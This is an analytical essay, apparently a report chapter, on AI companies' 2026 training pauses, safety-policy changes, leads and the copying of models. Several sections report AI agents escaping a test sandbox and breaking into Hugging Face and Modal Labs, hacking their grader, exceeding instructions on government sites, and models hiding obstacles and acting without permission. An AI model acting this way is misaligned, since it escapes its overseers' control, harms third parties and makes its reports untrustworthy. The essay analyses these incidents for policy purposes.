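For years, AI companies mostly promised to be careful later. In 2026 some of them began to delay training runs and releases, and these delays can be compared with the earlier promises.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, when it was still purely a non-profit, OpenAI made the most generous promise. It would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

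A follower that kept this promise would solve much of the leader's problem. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a follower would have zero hostility, so the leader could choose full safety however small its lead. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough for the promise to apply. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two months later, the companies were still competing to release the best model.

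### The first Claude

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. It chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

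Anthropic kept Claude back for almost a year, longer than any of the delays in 2026. But OpenAI started the race to sell chatbots about eight months into that delay, which is what the arithmetic of a lead predicts when a company acts alone. Anthropic probably lost a lot of business, since ChatGPT became the chatbot most people knew. However, it made the choice before anyone had shown how much a chatbot was worth, so the case is weak evidence of what the company would knowingly give up.

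### A written promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became more capable than it could safely handle. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

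Anthropic kept a commitment to pause training in its October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, the company would stop training it until that security was in place. But the company added that it might lower its requirements if a rival reached the same dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

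Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It had prepared the protections in advance, so it could release the model with them in place. The company announced no training pause under its Responsible Scaling Policy in the policy's first two and a half years.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped the promise to pause even if competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. TIME reported that the company now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under this rule, the company can stop delaying as soon as a rival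 catches up.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nine months later, in November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The 2024 policy had treated much the same ability as a reason for stronger security. It would have required Anthropic to put that security in place or stop training, whereas the new policy let the company decide for itself what to do.

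### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data) and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

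Amodei adds that the agents tried to hack the system that graded them, and that some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training.

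OpenAI soon had another reason to slow down. Early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of cyberattack skill that the company's own safety policy defines as "critical". The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on August 8 that the company had paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and Astra's skills as evidence of growing risk.

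OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its Astra model for two weeks, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. The company also paused later training plans while it improved its safeguards. Mia Glaese, one of its safety leads, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal."

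OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after its post. The new monitoring may have a more lasting effect, since it takes about 20 percent extra compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is a large overhead, but a fast-growing company can absorb it. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, growth makes up for a 20 percent overhead in about seven weeks. Even permanent monitoring of this kind would therefore slow the company about as much as a single seven-week delay.

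### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work.

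Within nine hours, the leaders of four rival companies had endorsed slower development, but none specified a speed or date in their replies. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that they only wanted rules that favoured them, or were trying to influence the election.

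OpenAI did stop training again that month, but because of new incidents. On September 25 it said it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, hours later, the company announced it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

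Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the trigger was instead an internal model getting around security controls to reach the internet. The dates support this. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on October 1 after 11 days, so it must have stopped around September 20, several days before it told the public. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, so the pause had briefly held back its own research as well as its products.

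### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it said it would not release the model. Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

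With this decision, OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready while rivals were releasing theirs, but it kept working on stronger models. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and expected them to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at most about seven weeks after the earliest date planned for GPT-6.1.

It's less clear that OpenAI fixed the problem in those weeks. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reported that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This resembles the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding product greatly reduce these omissions.

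### Anthropic's six weeks

OpenAI had slowed down after its agents caused trouble or its tests went badly. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to at least January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic would use the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

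The company took three other steps that affect its speed:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Some launches had already slipped as a result.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and began to move more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

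Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, compares the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. AI Futures Project proposes a nine-month wait, about 20 times as long as Anthropic's. Anthropic's researchers can also keep using the previous model during the 14 days, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's offer to slow down almost absurdly small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Häggström had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. If it takes six more generations of Claude to get through an explosion, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waiting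 periods add up to only 12 weeks.

The six-week delay to pretraining is a bigger step. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length also loses more progress than it would have a year earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

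Gan's risk model allows a rough estimate of the effect of a six-week pause. Where a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a six-week pause lowers it to about 71 percent. This overstates the effect of Anthropic's delay, because the estimate is for a pause in all capability research, and a company that delays pretraining can still improve its existing models. But moving more than 100 people to safety work could matter more than the six weeks, since they will stay there indefinitely.

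### What the others released

Google showed little sign of slowing down after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. On November 18 it released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, when only selected users had access to it. On November 29, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's gains, according to Constantin.

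Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before announcing its delay. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that the model scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI later found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

The public frontier advanced faster that autumn, in the same months that four companies' leaders were calling for it to slow. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that would have added about 2.6 points in the 67 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. The score rose by five points in that time, almost twice the earlier rate.

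Two scores can't establish a new trend, and the models were probably far along in development before the companies decided to slow down. Anthropic's delay applies to a model that doesn't exist yet, so it could not affect the index before 2027. OpenAI's pauses may have delayed its releases by some weeks, and the index might have risen even faster without them, but any slowing of the frontier was too small to see.

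### Holding back a product or slowing research

These delays affected different parts of the companies' work:

| Case | Public release | Training | The company's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Held for almost a year | No limit announced | Used for safety research |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Delayed | Reinforcement learning on Astra stopped for two weeks | Some internal work stopped |
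| OpenAI, September 2026 | No limit announced | Latest models stopped for 11 days | Most advanced models stopped |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped | Work on later models continued | No limit announced |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | New frontier models held until filters improve | Next pretraining run delayed at least six weeks | New models kept out of capability research for 14 days |

The last two columns matter most for a capability explosion. Keeping a model from the public protects people from misuse and gives rivals less to copy, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model to build the next one. It may speed up that work, because the company can give its researchers the chips that would have served customers.

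In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. It had not released the model to the public but could still use it internally. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while calling for a slowdown. Howard doesn't want AI development to slow down, but he argues that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should make sure its own staff can't use it. Otherwise the frontier still advances and the company's advantage over everyone else grows.

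The 14-day wait goes a small way toward answering Howard's objection. It restricts the company itself and allows safety research with the new model to continue. OpenAI's September pause went further while it lasted, because it covered both training and internal use. Limits like these are harder for outsiders to check than a missed launch date. Anthropic's evaluators could check its waiting period, but rivals that heard nothing from them would have to take Anthropic's word.

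### Who pays for the delay

Anthropic's November 2 securities filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue reached $17 billion in the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 to 47 percent. The company also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

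A company with bills like these needs better models to keep attracting customers. But a delay in training may cost little at first. Anthropic can still sell its existing models, and it can serve more customers with the chips that pretraining would have used. The larger cost comes months later, if the next model comes out after a rival's and customers have already switched.

The company also had plenty of money when it announced the delay, having just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors did not punish it for slowing down. But the rise isn't good evidence that they welcomed the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and, Nolan notes, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours.

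OpenAI is less able to afford delays. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In December, Fortune reported that its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. By putting off its share sale, the company avoided pressure from public shareholders but gave up a large source of money. If its revenue stays flat, each delay to a model will be harder to fund.

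The US government isn't offering to share the burden of slowing down. After OpenAI's September pause, Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes". Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

### Short pauses, or the start of something larger

A sceptic can point out that no company stopped training for longer than a few weeks in 2026, and that the leading models kept improving. OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into other companies or strayed on government websites, when any firm would have had legal and commercial reasons to be careful. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused the company of working to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. If so, it probably did not want everyone to slow down. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone only months before that promise was needed.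 Anthropic also had its reputation to protect, because more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

A more hopeful reading is that the companies are becoming more willing to slow down. In 2022 Anthropic held back a product. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training, and in September it also stopped internal use. By November Anthropic was delaying its next generation of models without waiting for an incident, 11 weeks after Sacks dared it to act alone. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want to keep building, but in OpenAI's *People must remain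 in control of the future* they propose a limit on how far AI should surpass people.

The cases show that a company will sometimes slow down alone. They are much weaker evidence that a company can slow progress at the frontier, because rivals kept advancing and most of the delays were shorter than a typical gap between companies. They are also weak evidence about motives, since a company could have announced a six-week delay either to protect its reputation or to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

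It would be easier to tell them apart if a company kept waiting while a rival overtook it. Anthropic may face that choice in January. If its safety work isn't finished and its rivals have released stronger models, waiting another six weeks will hurt it more than the first six did. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even if every American rival waited too, they could extend the delay only a few times before losing their lead.

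## How long a lead survives copying and theft

A lead of 6 to 12 months can shrink even while the leader works at full speed, because followers copy and steal its work. How fast the lead shrinks depends on what they can take and how well they can use it.

### What followers can take

Followers make some of their progress independently of the leader. Researchers at different companies read the same papers, use similar chips and run into the same problems, so they often reach the same solutions within months of each other. Security can't prevent this, nor can it hide that an idea works once the leader sells a product based on it. A follower that sees a rival's model solve much harder problems can spend heavily on the same idea with less fear of wasting its money.

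| Route | What the follower gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | The method, and the skill to use it | The time and chips it spent on failed attempts |
| Seeing that something works | Confidence about where to look | The method |
| Published papers | The main idea, sometimes with code | The data, and details the authors left out |
| Distillation | Much of the stronger model's behaviour | The method behind it |
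| Stolen methods | Designs, code and training recipes | A trained model, and practice in building one |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | The know-how to build the next one |

None of these routes supplies chips. Most also don't transfer tacit skill, which engineers pick up by doing the work and rarely write down, such as how to rescue a failing training run.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets everything that model can do but has to build the next one itself. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Stolen methods don't come with a model, but they make the thief's own training more efficient until the methods go out of date. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a case of this second kind from 2024, when the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer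 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

During a capability explosion, stolen weights would give a thief much of the skill that thieves lack today, because a model that can do most AI research can also help build the next model. The thief's main constraint would then be access to chips.

A follower can distill a leader's model without breaking in, by asking it a great many questions and training on the good answers. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a smaller model. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 47 percent on a hard mathematics competition, while training on R1's answers brought it to 72.6 percent and took much less computing power. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation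 therefore helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake.

### GPT-2, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published a paper but released only a much smaller version, followed by larger ones over the next months. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the full size. They had no experience with language models, and they had to collect their own training text because OpenAI had kept its text private. The training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI held back its full model for nine months, until November, but a model of the same size was public after six.

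Two students could not afford to copy a frontier model today, but a large company or a government could, and those are the followers a leader in a capability explosion would worry about.

Theft of weights can be much faster. Meta announced its LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Training the largest model had taken Meta about three weeks on 2,048 chips, but anyone with the link could now have it in hours. By mid-March a programmer had written software that ran the smaller models on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had turned the smallest one into a passable chatbot for under $600 by training it on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Meta couldn't undo the leak, but the leak didn't show anyone how to build a better model than LLaMA.

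DeepSeek-R1 is the most relevant case for a race between countries. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users and did not publish the training method, but DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released the full o1 on December 17. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 34 days after o1 and a little over four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

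People disagree about how DeepSeek did it. Just Security reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers also saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. DeepSeek later said that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages it trained on may have included some of their output. DeepSeek's published method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, worked when other labs tried it. OpenAI probably helped DeepSeek most by showing that long reasoning worked, which it could not have hidden while selling o1.

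### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 several US companies published figures on distillation. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that each account might look like it belonged to an ordinary busy customer.

On September 8 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a much broader accusation against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from US models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement"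 of the companies' AI development strategy.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, said US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. But the ministry also said it was willing to hold talks with the US on AI. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears.

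The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is legitimate than about whether it happens. A leader thinking of slowing down needs to know how much of its followers' progress depends on it. The US agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Just Security quotes a weaker claim from Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, that distillation is part of the reason for their rapid progress. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress would slow considerably when American progress did. The less Chinese progress depends on distillation, the faster a pause would use up the American lead.

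Distilled models may also be weaker than they look. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of US models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kratsios was arguing for the US government's position, but some later test results are consistent with his claim.

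### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, AISI, regularly estimate the gap. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while most leading US models are closed. The gap between the two countries is therefore similar to the gap between open and closed models.

| Measured by | Comparison | Date | Gap in months |
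|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index | Best Chinese and US models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, overall index | Best open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, nine tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | May 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI, overall capability | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and US frontier | July 2026 | About 6 |
| AISI, cyberattack skills | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed frontier | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
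| Epoch AI, cyberattack skills | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed frontier | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and uses it to measure how far Chinese models lag behind US ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date on which the best US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The largest gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

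Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models uses a more lenient test of whether the followers have caught up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of them. If the open model must have the higher score, the average gap rises from four months to six. The open models were also eight points behind on average, or about seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, which is closer to the six-month gap.

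CAISI puts models and tasks on a common scale, on which a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. It also uses tests that developers haven't seen, which make a large difference in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored 91 percent on a public set of hard science questions. On CAISI's private test, which asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, scored 80.

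The same model can therefore seem close to the frontier or far behind it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level overall with a US model released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the gap at 3.4 months, using Artificial Analysis's index. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek put its V4 model 3 to 6 months behind, whereas CAISI estimated about 8. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

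When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the best US models at building web pages and apps in tests run by the company Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the US advantage. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models at cyberattacks. The institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best US models completed 28.5.

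The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. This is plausible because US companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyberattacks, so a follower would find few good answers to copy. Help with AI research may be harder to restrict, because much of that research looks like ordinary programming.

All of these estimates compare models that testers could use and leave out those that US companies keep to themselves, so the true gap is probably larger. They also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. If the leader stops advancing, or if the follower has far fewer chips, the follower will take a different amount of time to catch up.

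### Why a six-month gap could take a year to close

AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, which agrees with most of these measurements. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling US models and using algorithms discovered in the US. Taking a year to close a six-month gap would mean China was progressing at half the earlier US pace.

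The estimate of a year is a judgement rather than a measurement, since no leading country has ever halted. It also applies only if all American companies stop. A single company that stops can't count on having a year, because China can keep learning from the others, and so can the company's American rivals, who are usually only a few months behind it.

### Could policy make the lead longer?

In May 2026, Anthropic argued in *2028* that US policy could create a much larger lead, and that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the US and its allies act soon. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they stay close by getting around export controls (smuggling US chips or renting them in other countries) and by distilling US models. It expects the gap to widen if governments stop both.

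China is severely short of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. With tighter controls, the US might have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chip smuggling is also extensive. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

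But a follower can do a lot with few chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking on less than a hundredth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. Kimi came out four months later and scored only about two points lower on Epoch AI's index. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is rough, and Kimi may have benefited from distillation, since Moonshot is one of the six companies the US agencies accused. Even so, chip controls alone seem unlikely to produce a two-year lead.

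Anthropic responds to this kind of objection by arguing that researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, so an advantage in compute eventually becomes an advantage in algorithms. This will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because they run on the same chips. But nobody has yet seen whether this effect would outweigh copying. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its competitors.

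### Whether a lead grows or fades

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the US think tank RAND, examines when an early lead lasts. It models two rival economies and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The mathematical term λ is the rate at which the quality gap would grow or shrink if the other two gaps had no effect on it. If λ is −0.3 a year, copying halves the quality gap every 2.3 years. If λ is 0.5 a year, the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement and the gap doubles every 1.4 years.

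Even a gap that would otherwise fade can grow. Better AI leads to wider use, at a rate ρ, and wider use teaches developers how to improve their AI, at a rate β. If the gap in use fades at its own rate λ′ and hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

βρ > λλ′.

For example, if both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the lead grows when β and ρ are both above 0.2.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which the leading economy had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly widened the gap in the runs that didn't converge. When investment responded quickly, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a 24-month one.

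These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which makes it positive in five runs out of eight whatever the model's other settings. The runs also don't include a leader that chooses to slow down. In the model, a lead grows most reliably when AI speeds up its own improvement. A cautious leader would be trying to restrain that process, so it has to assume that its lead will shrink.

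### What one theft does to the schedule

Suppose takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the leader is 12 months ahead, the low end of Anthropic's range. Under the T + L formula, the follower finishes at month 30. The leader can therefore spread its 18 months of progress over 30 months, moving at 60 percent of full speed.

Suppose a thief gives the follower the leader's weights just as the takeoff period begins. The lead falls to two months, the time the follower needs to get the model running and start using it for research. The follower now finishes at month 20. The leader has lost 10 of its 12 spare months and has to move at 90 percent of full speed to stay ahead.

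If the theft happens later, the damage depends on how the leader has used its lead. A leader that moves steadily at 60 percent of full speed has used six of its 12 spare months by month 15. If a theft then cuts the remaining six to two, it gets eight months of delay in total. A leader that ran at full speed for those 15 months, saving all its delay for the end, would get only two months after the same theft. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to use some of a lead early, even if safety researchers can do more with a month near the end.

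A follower short of chips would gain less from theft. If it had the stolen model from the start but could do research at only half the leader's speed, it would finish at month 38 instead of month 20. But this protection disappears if thieves take the finished model, because the follower then needs only enough chips to run it, however slow its own research has been.

### Slowing down to improve security

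RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It describes five levels of security. The lowest stops amateurs, the middle one stops criminal gangs and most dishonest insiders, and the highest would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues concluded that no company could yet reach the highest level, which would require new research and government help.

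They recommended several steps that companies could take much sooner, such as keeping all copies of their weights in a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people and programs access them, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. Some of these measures slow research, because staff can no longer freely copy a model or try it in new software. Methods are even harder to protect than weights, since researchers have to discuss them to do their jobs and can take what they know to another employer.

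AI Futures Project says US companies are still far from secure against states. If they race to superhuman AI with their current security, China might get it almost immediately afterwards. The group therefore thinks slowing down while quickly improving security might leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most. Anthropic has cited protection against theft as one reason for its own training delay.

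In the earlier example, the leader finishes at month 18 if it goes at full speed. If thieves then take the final model, the follower has it running by month 20, and the leader is only two months ahead. If the leader instead takes 24 months and uses the extra time to secure its weights against theft, the follower has to do its own research and finishes at month 30. The leader gives up half its original lead but finishes six months ahead instead of two.

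Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely the theft is. If the chance of theft at full speed is *q*, a leader that races can expect to finish

12 − 10*q*

months ahead. This is less than six if *q* is above 60 percent. Below that, racing gives the larger expected lead, though the leader would have six fewer months for safety research. The calculation also assumes that six months is enough to make the weights safe. That is optimistic if the thief is a major state, and if the work fails, the leader will have spent half its lead and may still lose the rest.

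Better security would do less to protect a company's lead over its American rivals. They can hire its staff, study its products and run their own experiments on comparable numbers of chips, so they can catch up without stealing anything.

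## Whether the leading group would act as one

The staff whom rivals hire away also help decide how fast the leading group moves. A chief executive can order a slowdown, but the order lasts only as long as the board keeps that executive. Investors can refuse to fund the next data centre. Cloud companies expect payment for chips reserved for the developer, whether or not it trains a model on them. Senior researchers have much of the skill needed for a training run, and the rest of the staff can stop coming to work.

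An AI company's investors can also be its suppliers and competitors. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent chips to it, and Google also competes with it to build the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to shield cautious decisions from commercial pressure. OpenAI put its business under the board of a non-profit, which owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. In 2023 Anthropic set up a trust whose members own no shares and would eventually choose most of the directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent.

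### The split that created Anthropic

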